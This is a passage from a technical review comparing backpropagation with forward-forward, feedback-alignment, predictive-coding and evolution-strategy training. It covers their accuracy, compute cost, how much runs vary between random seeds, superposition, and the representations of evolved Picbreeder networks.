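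Chen then tested an 11-layer forward-forward network on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and full-size photographs, where it scored only 49.4%. Chen compares this with 75.6% for backpropagation, but the comparison is rough because that figure comes from a different and much deeper network that learned its features without labels.

Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026) provide a better comparison on the same data in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*. Ordinary goodness measures how active each feature is but ignores which features occur together. They added the activity of learned mixtures of features and trained the part of each layer that turns goodness into a class prediction. Their network with 16 convolutional layers reached 73.0%, compared with 87.6% for backpropagation. Much of the shortfall at 49.4% is therefore probably due to the weakness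 of Chen's particular method, but a gap of almost 15 points remains. When Jiang and colleagues allowed backpropagation within blocks of four layers, accuracy rose to 84.0%.

Claims that forward-forward learning has caught up with backpropagation also depend on the baseline. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues' method scored 70.8% and their backpropagation baseline scored 70.2%. Chen's backpropagation baseline, a similar eight-layer network, scored 73.2%, and Gong and colleagues' baseline scored 69.1%. These baselines differ by more than many of the improvements reported for forward-forward learning.

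Gong and colleagues compared forward-forward learning with backpropagation on the full ImageNet, using an eight-layer network, and forward-forward learning reached half the accuracy. Their best forward-forward accuracy, 51.6%, required a version of ResNet-18 with four times the usual number of channels. This version has about 16 times as many weights, because most layers have four times as many inputs and outputs. They report no backpropagation result for this wider network.

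Training layers separately doesn't rule out good results on ImageNet, as Belilovsky and colleagues' greedy method showed.

### Learned feedback and predictive coding

Direct feedback alignment improves considerably when the feedback can learn. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, note that the correct error signal for a layer depends on its current activities, which a fixed random matrix can't take into account. Their method works as follows:

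1. Split the network into modules, and attach a small two-layer network to each module except the last.
2. Train each small network to predict the label from its module's activities.
3. Send the output error to each module through the slopes of its small network, instead of back through all the later modules.

Plain direct feedback alignment reached 72.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer network divided into four modules. Training the feedback raised accuracy to 73.8%, making the feedback nonlinear raised it to 76.0%, and doing both raised it to 85.4%.

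Their ImageNet networks had only three modules, each trained internally with backpropagation, so most of the credit assignment still followed the chain rule. When they split the network into 16 modules, the most they tested, the method scored 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 50.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.2% and 68.0% for backpropagation.

Predictive coding has come closer to backpropagation on ImageNet. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, researchers trained a ten-layer convolutional network by nudging its output slightly towards the target, then slightly away from it. They used the difference between the two states the network settled into as the update. Nudging in both directions cancels much of the error that comes from using a nudge of finite size, so the update is closer to backpropagation's gradient. A more common method in predictive coding,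 which holds the output partway to the target, did about as well on CIFAR-100 but much worse on a version of ImageNet with tiny images.

Much deeper predictive coding networks exist, but only for easy tasks. *μPC* trained networks of up to 128 fully connected layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, reaching about 98% and 89% accuracy. The networks trained on harder data in these experiments were only moderately deep.

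The table compares the main results on large photographs. The predictive coding figures are top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

| Method | Network and data | Alternative | Backpropagation | Was compute matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding with small nudges | 10 layers, ImageNet | 86.8% (top-5) | 87.8% (top-5) | No, settling adds computation |
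| Learned direct feedback, 3 modules | ResNet-32, ImageNet | 61.3% | 69.2% | Roughly, but the small networks add some |
| Learned direct feedback, 3 modules | Small vision Transformer, ImageNet | 66.3% | 73.6% | Roughly, but the small networks add some |
| Plain direct feedback, 3 modules | ResNet-32, ImageNet | 44.2% | 69.2% | Roughly |
| Plain direct feedback, 3 modules | Small vision Transformer, ImageNet | 0.7% | 73.6% | Roughly |
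| Forward-forward, Jiang and colleagues | 16 convolutional layers, ImageNet-100 | 73.0% | 87.6% | Roughly, with similar speed per image |
| Forward-forward, Gong and colleagues | 8 layers, ImageNet | 23.0% | 46.2% | Not reported |

Methods that stay closer to backpropagation's gradient tend to do better. The networks, data and measures differ too much for an exact ranking, but Lin and colleagues tested plain and learned feedback on the same networks, so those two can be compared directly. If this pattern holds, results about gradient descent apply most directly to the alternatives most likely to train large models.

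### Pretraining a language model with evolution strategies

The most ambitious attempt to pretrain a language model without gradients is by Sarkar and colleagues, who used EGGROLL, their efficient version of evolution strategies. Their model is a recurrent network with six layers of width 256 that predicts text one character at a time. Its weights are all eight-bit integers, and its only nonlinearity comes from clipping values that exceed the integer range. Ordinary backpropagation can't train it directly because rounding to integers leaves no useful gradients.

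With a population of 1,048,576 perturbed copies, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation with SGD, did worse, at 3.58. Both models are weak, because a loss of 3.40 bits corresponds to choosing among about 10.6 equally likely characters, and 3.58 bits to about 12.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training rule, because the two networks also have different architectures and the Transformer used 32-bit numbers instead of integers. The Transformer also used plain SGD, which works poorly on Transformers. Researchers usually train them with Adam, so the baseline was probably well below what backpropagation could achieve.

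The largest difference is in computation. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that their largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline. The number of passes through the network differs even more. Both methods used 16 text sequences per update. If each copy reads one sequence, ES need 1,048,576 forward passes per update. Backpropagation needs 16 training passes, each of which requires about as much computation as three forward passes, so the total is equivalent to 48 forward passes. For sequences of equal length, the ratio is about 22,000. GPU-hours probably rose much less because integer arithmetic is fast and backpropagation on a batch of 16 sequences leaves most of a modern GPU idle.

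The experiment shows that ES can train a language model from scratch, and that a larger population can extract more from the same amount of text. This could be useful where data are scarce and computation is plentiful. With a population of only two copies, as in MeZO, the model did much worse.

### Why the cost grows

ES become expensive because random directions carry little information about each weight. If g is the gradient, d the number of weights and ε a random direction, one copy gives the estimate (g·ε)ε. This equals g on average, but averaging N copies leaves noise with a squared length of

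(d + 1)·|g|²/N

With a million copies of a network that has five million weights, the squared length of the noise is still about five times that of the gradient. To keep this ratio constant, the number of copies must grow in proportion to the number of weights. Each copy also takes more computation in a larger network, so doubling the number of weights roughly quadruples the computation per update.

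Fine-tuning can work with far fewer copies than pretraining. Thirty can be enough to fine-tune a model with billions of weights, while pretraining a tiny one benefited from a million. This may be because, as Malladi and colleagues argued, a pretrained model's loss is strongly curved in only a few directions, so noise in the others does little harm. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion weights, far larger than the one they pretrained.

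The extra computation in predictive coding comes from settling. An error at the output moves back one layer per settling step, so it takes about as many steps as the network has layers to reach the first layer. Each step also involves every layer, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the computation on a conventional computer. *μPC* used as many steps as there were hidden layers, and accuracy fell with only one step, especially in deeper networks.

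Even that many steps may not be enough for the activities to settle fully. The energy is often steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, like a long, narrow valley. If it curves 100 times as strongly in one direction as in another, a step small enough for the steep direction covers only about 1% of the remaining distance in the flat one, so reducing that distance to 1% of its starting value takes about 460 steps. *μPC* found that this imbalance grows with width, training time and especially depth. Its method made deep networks trainable without removing the imbalance.

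Forward-forward learning adds little computation per update, but it is less accurate, and wider networks or longer training may be needed to compensate. Its main attraction is lower memory use. Jiang and colleagues measured 39% less peak memory than with ordinary backpropagation, partly because their forward-forward network had about a quarter as many weights. Chen used a stronger baseline, in which backpropagation processes a batch in two halves and adds up the gradients. On a graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory, this baseline used 4.2 gigabytes and processed 157 images a second, while forward-forward learning used 7.9 gigabytes and processed 138.

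### What result would change the picture

Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that network architectures have diversified much more than training rules. The largest demonstrations still use either backpropagation or methods that closely follow its gradient or pass errors through the network. Part of backpropagation's advantage comes from current processors, so a rule that performs poorly on them could do better on hardware designed for it.

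A convincing counterexample would be a large language model trained from scratch with a local or gradient-free rule, without backpropagation inside large modules. It would have to match a well-tuned backpropagation baseline using the same total compute, and keep matching it as both models grew. Comparisons at several sizes would matter more than a single record, because many of these methods came close to backpropagation on small tasks but fell behind on larger ones.

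## Whether the final network depends on the path training took

Two networks with the same accuracy can have learned different things, so a rule that matched backpropagation's scores could still produce systems whose behaviour is harder to predict. Several separate observations count as evidence of path dependence, meaning that details of the training run affect how the final model behaves:

- Runs that differ only in their random seed generalize differently.
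- The finished models fall into distinct groups instead of a continuous range.
- A run that enters one group early in training stays there.
- A test halfway through training predicts how the finished model behaves.
- A small early change to the training has lasting effects.

Results can vary between seeds without depending on the path training took. Guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits the data, has no path, yet two draws can give different functions. Variation between seeds therefore shows that the data don't determine the final network, but other evidence is needed to show that the history of the run matters.

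### Different weights, different behaviour

Changing the random seed can alter a network's weights, its behaviour on data like the training data, or its behaviour on other data. Most safety arguments depend on the last of these, because they concern situations that training didn't cover.

In the two-weight network, gradient flow from (0.5, 2) ends near (0.93, 2.15), and from (−0.5, −2) it ends near (−0.93, −2.15). The weights have opposite signs, but both networks compute y = 2x for every input. By contrast, the starting point affects the predictions of the model y = a·p + b·q when it is trained on the single example p = q = 1 with target 2. Gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount, so a − b stays constant. A start at (0, 0) leads to (1, 1), and a start at (1, 0) leads to (1.5, 0.5). Both solutions fit the example, but for p = 1, q = 0 they predict 1 and 1.5. Further training on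 this example also can't undo an early intervention that shifts a − b.

Researchers often compare networks by mixing their weights in different proportions and checking whether the loss rises in between. A rise is called a barrier, and networks without one have linear mode connectivity. This test doesn't measure behaviour directly. The weights (0.93, 2.15) and (−0.93, −2.15) give the same function, but there is a barrier between them because the loss is 2 at their midpoint, (0, 0). Every mixture of (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) fits perfectly, although the two disagree about the new input. The lack of a barrier on the straight path between ES and GRPO solutions is therefore weak evidence that those models behave alike.

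### Evidence from gradient descent

The best-known evidence comes from BERT, an early language model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. Accuracy on ordinary test data ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

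They then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all the second's words, so that "the nurse called the pilot" would imply "the pilot called the nurse". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. On similar pairs with passive sentences, it ranged only from 0% to 4%, so the runs agreed but were almost always wrong. Path dependence was therefore strong for some kinds of sentence and almost absent for others.

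Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for barriers between these same models. Earlier work on images had found none between models fine-tuned from one pretrained network. Here, barriers usually separated models that did well on the shortcut test from those that did badly, while models within each group were connected. One group largely ignored word order, and the other relied on shortcuts based on sentence structure. In a paraphrase task, some runs near the boundary between groups moved to the better-generalizing group late in training, while runs near the centre of either group settled more firmly into it. An early test could therefore predict the final strategy of many runs. The groups also differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy, which may partly explain the barriers.

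All these runs started from one pretrained model. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining itself in *PolyPythias*, using ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model in which the loss suddenly jumped. Agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If chance alone would produce 25% agreement, a score of 0.5 means that two runs gave the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models this small get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement may be guesswork. Statistics of the weights showed that the two bad runs were going wrong long before their scores fell, but reliably predicting a run's final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

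Differences between seeds may shrink as models get larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the predictions of models trained from five of these seeds. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged as they began to use context. After about 2,000 steps, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions for rare words were further apart at the end than at the start, so models that agree more on average may still differ in unusual cases.

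Average scores can hide such differences. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average over several benchmarks varied by 0.5 points across three pretraining seeds, while a grammar benchmark varied by 1.6. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with three seeds and measured cognitive biases like those psychologists find in people. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, though scores on general knowledge varied less.

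### A lottery among 278 pretraining runs

The most direct evidence about behaviour off the training distribution comes from Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning question used only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere. The main test used questions that mixed the two groups.

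The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, and the median model scored 89% on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning. On the mixed questions, the best accuracy each model reached ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Models with the lowest pretraining loss were no more likely than the others to reach 30%. For most models, the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. When Yang and Park combined the starting weights of ten runs with one another's data orders, a run's success did not carry over to the new combinations that shared its weights or its order.

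The timing of the data also mattered. Some models never saw a statement relating the two groups of cities during pretraining. Supplying those statements afterwards didn't help. None of 25 runs reached 20.5% on the mixed questions, while 22% of the ordinary models did. If the runs were independent and each had a 22% chance of reaching that level, the chance that none would is about 0.2%.

Yang and Park also tried to turn poor models into good ones. Training a poor model to copy a good model's outputs on pretraining text raised the two models' agreement on the most likely next token from 81% to about 84%, but the poor model's accuracy on the mixed questions stayed near 7%. Training it to copy the good model's internal activities raised its accuracy to about 28%. Two models can therefore agree closely on the training distribution but differ internally in ways that affect later generalization.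 Training a language model with 160 million weights to copy the internal activities of one trained from a different seed also raised its accuracy on questions that required combining two facts, from 25.6% to 40.3%.

### Layers trained separately

Freezing early layers should make chance differences in what they learn permanent. *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units* (2018) trains a first layer with a local rule, freezes it, and trains another layer on top with labels. If the first layer happens to discard information the second needs, later training can't restore it, whereas under backpropagation a later error signal could. In standard forward-forward learning, all the layers keep changing, but early ones never change to suit later ones, so differences between runs with different random seeds could persist in a similar way.

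Forward-forward training might instead make the final network depend less on the path, because each layer solves a smaller problem than the whole network does, and a smaller problem may have fewer distinct solutions. No published study seems to have measured how much forward-forward networks vary between seeds on inputs outside the training distribution, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

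### Hebbian learning and predictive coding

In Hebbian learning, the order of the data affects how much the final weights depend on the training path. When the data are well mixed, a neuron trained with Oja's rule reaches the same principal component, up to sign, from almost any starting weights. In competitive learning with a constant learning rate, though, a neuron's weights are an average of the inputs it has responded to, with recent inputs counting more. Under the simplified rule Δw = η(x − w), an input from k updates ago counts (1 − η)^k times as much as the latest one. For η = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 updates and under 1% after 500. If a long run of cats comes before a long run of dogs, a neuron that responds to both ends up representing dogs.

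Networks trained with SGD, like those trained with Hebbian learning, forget early data when the data arrive in blocks. The order of the data hardly mattered in Andrews's experiment with spike timing. When neurons compete, the starting weights also matter because they help determine which neuron learns which feature, but two neurons can swap roles without changing what the network computes.

A network trained with predictive coding should depend less on the order of its training data than one trained with backpropagation, because settling reduces interference between new and old learning. It can still reach different solutions from different starting weights.

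Two studies compared how closely network activity resembles that of the visual cortex under backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, using several seeds for each rule. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) found little variation between seeds for backpropagation and feedback alignment, and moderate variation for the other two. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) averaged over five seeds per rule. Neither result shows how much behaviour varies between seeds on unfamiliar data.

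### The feedback matrix as a second seed

Drawing new random feedback for each run adds variation, but random feedback can also reduce the influence of the starting weights. In the two-weight network, a feedback weight of +1 moves starting weights of (0.5, 2) to about (0.88, 2.26) and starting weights of (−0.5, −2) to about (2.43, 0.82). Both pairs end up positive, whereas under backpropagation the first stays positive and the second stays negative. Refinetti and colleagues found that deeper networks trained with the same feedback also tended to end with similar weights. Using the same feedback in every run should therefore make the final weights more alike.

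This needn't affect behaviour. When Refinetti and colleagues gave two-layer sigmoidal networks new starting weights and new feedback in each run, every network still learned the target function perfectly. These results cover weights and ordinary test error, so they don't show how much the feedback affects behaviour outside the training distribution.

### Averaging and drift in evolution strategies

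Evolution strategies average over many perturbed copies of the network, which should make training runs more alike on the scored task. But the noise also moves the weights in directions that don't affect the score, and runs should differ more in those directions.

The model y = a·p + b·q shows both effects. Evolution strategies keep a + b close to 2, as gradient descent does, but the score doesn't depend on a − b, so that difference follows a random walk. After T updates with N copies and step size α, the prediction for p = 1, q = 0 varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about α√(T/2N). For α = 0.1 and T = 1,000, this is about 0.45 with 25 copies and 0.22 with 100.

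Measurements on language models partly fit this picture. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to answer briefly, the standard deviation of the final reward over four runs was 0.008 for ES and 0.038 for the GRPO setting with the closest average. The four-task sequence of Hoy and colleagues gave these standard deviations over three seeds:

| Measurement | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, just after training on it | 0.7 points | 4.9 points |
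| Maths accuracy, just after training on it | 0.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Maths accuracy of the original model | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Countdown accuracy, after three more tasks | 8.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Maths accuracy, after two more tasks | 1.0 points | 5.8 points |
| Change in outputs on other tasks, relative to the trained task | 0.41 | 0.11 |

ES runs varied less than GRPO runs on the task just trained, but more in how much training on one task changed outputs on others. Countdown was the only earlier task on which accuracy varied more under ES. The original model is the same in every run, so its 4-point variation must come from the evaluation, and much of GRPO's variation in maths may come from there too. With only three seeds, one unusual run can also dominate a standard deviation.

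### Lineages in genetic search

A genetic algorithm mutates copies of its best networks without averaging them. If only the best 20 networks in each generation have offspring, a standard result in population genetics implies that all the survivors will descend from a single ancestor after about 40 generations, even if survival is random. Selection for high scores usually makes this happen sooner.

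Every later network then inherits whatever that ancestor happened to do on inputs the score doesn't cover, until new mutations change it. Two searches will have different ancestors, so genetic search should be more path dependent than ES. Larger populations, or several populations that occasionally exchange networks, would slow the takeover by one lineage. This is a prediction from how the algorithm works, not a measured result.

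### An experiment to compare the rules

Researchers could settle much of this by training one architecture on the same data with each rule and many seeds, then comparing the spread of behaviour on other data. The city task would suit this because its true geometry is known, though some rules may need an easier version. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose training data that fit more than one rule, and test data on which those rules give different answers.
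2. Vary the starting weights, the data order and the method's own randomness (such as the feedback matrix or the perturbations) in all combinations. Varying one at a time could miss effects like those Yang and Park found when they recombined starting weights and data orders.
3. Save each network when it reaches the same training loss. Forward-forward and Hebbian networks need a common classifier for this, because their own objectives aren't comparable with the others.
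4. Repeat the comparison at several losses, because stopping backpropagation early to match a weaker rule could itself change how the network generalizes.
5. Measure how much accuracy varies between seeds on the other data, how often pairs of networks agree on single examples, and whether the networks form groups.
6. Test the networks halfway through training too, and check whether the results predict their final behaviour.

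Estimating how much results vary between runs takes many seeds. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is typically off by about half its value, and one from 50 runs by about a tenth. Detecting rare outcomes also takes many runs. If 5.4% of runs generalize well, as in the city experiment, an experiment with ten seeds would include none of them 57% of the time, and one with 50 seeds 6% of the time.

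The test set must also be large, because a small one can give equally good networks different scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test error was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation due to real differences in quality was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08.

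On a task with only a few dozen training examples, guess-and-check could serve as a baseline. If its networks varied as much as those trained with backpropagation, all of the variation could come from the data and architecture allowing different solutions. If another training rule produced networks that varied much more than guess-and-check's, that rule would be adding path dependence.

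## Superposition and the organization of features inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a network's activities and weights to work out how it reaches its answers. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the activities represent, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, which makes the network harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one feature. Whether another training rule would produce more readable networks depends on why neurons mix features.

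### Why the best solution can share neurons

One cause is superposition, a network's use of fewer neurons than features, so that features share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a small network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter list of activities h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is the weight matrix, Wᵀ is its transpose, and b is a list of adjustable constants. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. The features are sparse, meaning each is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

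The smallest case has two equally important features and one neuron. With weights (1, 0), the neuron represents only the first feature, and the network recovers it perfectly. For the second feature, the best possible output is a constant equal to that feature's average value.

With weights (1, −1), the features share the neuron. If only the first is active, h is positive, so the first output is correct and the ReLU sets the second to zero. If only the second is active, h is negative, so the second output is correct and the first is zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, and each output is then off by the smaller of the two values.

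If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the average loss is p/3 − p²/4 for the unshared neuron and p²/3 for the shared one:

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss, one feature only | Loss, shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 4/7. Any solution without sharing ignores at least one feature, so its loss is at least the value in the middle column. The optimum itself therefore uses superposition when features are sparse.

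The activation function makes it useful for features to share neurons, because it removes much of the interference between them. Elhage and colleagues show that their model never benefits from sharing without the ReLU. They trained two-neuron networks with the ReLU to store five features. When the features were always active, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

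Any learning rule that minimizes this loss well should produce superposition, whether it uses backpropagation, predictive coding, random feedback or evolution strategies. But a rule can get stuck at a worse solution. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting and discarded the one with the highest loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay also changes the degree of superposition in toy models. Evolution strategies might do the same, because smoothing added a term like weight decay in the two-weight network.

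The argument doesn't cover rules with a different objective. The neuron that followed Oja's rule ended with equal weights for its two inputs, p and q. It is polysemantic because it responds to both, but it doesn't store extra features, since no later layer could recover p and q separately from its output.

### Polysemantic neurons that arise by chance

Neurons can also mix features when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who studied this in simplified models and observed it in trained ones. Random starting weights can make several features begin to settle on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there.

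If each of 100 features is assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, the expected number of feature pairs that share a neuron is about five (4,950 possible pairs divided by 1,000 neurons). With 10,000 neurons, it is about 0.5.

This kind of mixing could depend on the training rule, because the rule can affect how training starts and what keeps features in place. Feedback alignment, for example, can start with all forward weights at zero. That removes the randomness in the starting weights, but the random feedback weights might reintroduce it. Competition between Hebbian neurons could also change which features get mixed.

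To establish superposition, researchers have to show that they can recover more features from a layer than it has neurons. Finding polysemantic neurons isn't enough, because neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

### Features under other rules

Tosato and colleagues found category-specific groups of neurons in forward-forward networks. These groups may make the networks easier to interpret, but they don't show how many features a layer stores.

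Another way to compare features is by how closely they resemble brain activity. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, from April 2026, compared identical small convolutional networks trained with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, plus an untrained one. The brain data came from three people who viewed 720 photographs in a scanner. For every pair of photographs, the analysis measured how much the responses differed in a brain area and in a network layer. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences.

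In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained network scored 0.053, backpropagation 0.022 and feedback alignment 0.009. In an area that responds to object shape, backpropagation scored 0.008, predictive coding and spike-timing plasticity 0.004, and the untrained network −0.003. The differences between the trained networks there were too small to be reliable.

The V1 result did not hold up. In November, the same researcher traced the untrained network's lead to a choice in the analysis (Leutenegger, 2026, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*). The lead appears when the analysis keeps a response pattern common to all the images. The comparison then mostly reflects how strongly each image drives the brain area, which in V1 depends on the image's contrast. When Leutenegger instead fitted the network's activities to the brain responses, the network trained with backpropagation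 beat the untrained one in two data sets. A simple measure of brightness and contrast did better than every network.

Leutenegger did not re-test feedback alignment's low score. The random feedback may not be the direct cause of that score, because the feedback alignment networks started with weights about 2.4 times as large as those of the backpropagation networks and reached only 38.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.0%. The comparison is weak evidence about which rule gives the most brain-like features.

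### How people evolved the Picbreeder networks

Networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, show a much starker difference in internal organization. Each picture came from its own small network, which takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture. Researchers can draw the activity of each hidden neuron in the same way, which shows everything the neuron does.

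Picbreeder changed the networks with a version of NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), an evolutionary algorithm that alters a network's structure as well as its weights:

1. Create a set of small random networks.
2. Show the user 15 pictures, from which the user picks one or more parents.
3. Combine the parents if there are several, then mutate the result by changing weights or adding connections and neurons. Each neuron has its own activation function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve.
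4. Repeat until the user publishes a picture, which other users can then develop further.

The site had no target picture. Users followed whatever looked interesting and often ended up with a picture quite different from the one they started with.

### The same picture from differently organized networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took three of these networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rebuilt each one as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights to reproduce each picture, using gradient descent on all the pixels at each of 100,000 steps. The resulting pictures looked practically identical to the originals.

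The evolved skull network's hidden neurons show left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, most hidden neurons show irregular patches, and the two halves of the picture match only at the output.

Changing one weight at a time also showed the difference. In the evolved networks, this could open the skull's mouth or swing the apple's stem while leaving the rest of the picture intact. In the copies, it mostly distorted the picture.

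Kumar and colleagues call the copies' organization fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what a single mechanism could do, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified, factored representation.

The function y = |x| gives a simple example of fracture. Suppose one neuron outputs x for positive inputs and another outputs −x for negative ones. A unified network adds the two outputs and multiplies the sum by one weight, k. A fractured network multiplies them by separate weights, k₁ and k₂, before adding. When all these weights are 1, both networks compute |x|. Changing k alters the slope on both sides equally, whereas changing k₁ alone breaks the symmetry.

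Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the copies contain well-organized features spread across neurons instead of lying in single ones. They looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions, and they still found disorder. Copies that used only ReLU neurons were disordered too.

Some researchers suspect that the same problem affects large language models, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests it used separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, either because it had a single mechanism or because its separate ones covered more cases. Other researchers have found regular patterns inside language models for counting, days of the week and colours.

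### Does the organization affect later learning?

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tested whether the evolved networks forget less when training continues. Lehman and Stanley, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, trained the skull network only on pixels around the mouth, first to open the mouth in small stages and then to close it. After each cycle, they checked whether the rest of the skull still looked the same. They fine-tuned every network with ordinary gradient descent.

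Over 30 cycles, the evolved networks forgot less than gradient-trained ones on all four changes that suited their organization. Every network forgot a great deal on a fifth change, an X painted on one side of the skull, so the advantage depends on what the network learns next.

The changes that suited the evolved networks had come from varying single weights in those same networks, which could have given them an unfair advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore made two new versions of the skull with an image-editing model. The evolved network again forgot less in the long run, but measured by pixel error, its advantage took 26 to 67 cycles to appear. Other edited pictures worked less well.

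Two further tests suggest that organization affects forgetting. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks increased forgetting, even though the pictures were the same at the start. Training new butterfly networks with a penalty for asymmetric activities reduced forgetting by 47%, while rewarding the wrong symmetry increased it.

The test measures entanglement more than fracture. In the fractured network for |x|, training on positive inputs would leave k₂ unchanged, so it would cause no forgetting on negative inputs.

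### More regular features with gradient descent

Gradient descent can also produce more regular features if the objective rewards them. In Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, whose authors again include Lehman and Stanley, the main network trains alongside a second one called an autoencoder. The autoencoder tries to compress the main network's activities into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The main network minimizes

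task loss + λ · reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the added term. Activities that follow a regular pattern are easier to compress. The autoencoder learns only from the activities it already reconstructs best, so the main network has to make the others more regular.

On the butterfly picture, the method produced more symmetric neurons than plain gradient descent. However, results varied with the random seed, and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate.

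Sheppard and colleagues also measured the effect on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. They trained a small Transformer on half of all division problems in modular arithmetic (modulo 97) and counted the steps until it solved at least 99% of the other half. Some versions of the method compressed attention weights, which determine how much a Transformer draws on each token. The table gives medians over eight seeds:

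| What the autoencoder compresses | Steps with weight decay | Steps without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One attention link, across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| A layer's attention, one problem at a time | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| A layer's neurons, one problem at a time | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| One neuron, across problems | 48,000 | Only one of eight runs succeeded |

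The best version was about 12 times as fast as weight decay alone, and 114 times as fast as training with neither, although two of its eight runs without weight decay failed. These ratios compare training steps and leave out the compute needed to run the autoencoder. Some of the benefit came from forcing activities through a narrow bottleneck. When a layer's activities or attention passed through a random autoencoder that was never trained, training was still 2.4 to 3 times as fast as with weight decay alone.

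### What else differed between the Picbreeder networks and their copies

The Picbreeder comparison changed much more than the training rule. People chose the parents from mutated offspring, and people tend to like symmetry. A network whose mutations looked good was also likely to have more descendants. Changing single weights and looking at the resulting images therefore tests a property that selection had favoured, whereas gradient descent only had to match the pixels.

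The evolved networks also started small and grew, developing useful patterns in a helpful order. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull, so later features could build on it. The copies were full-size from the start and had to learn the whole picture at once. Kumar and colleagues tried using gradient descent to train the original evolved architecture, with its sparse connections, but all three runs got stuck.

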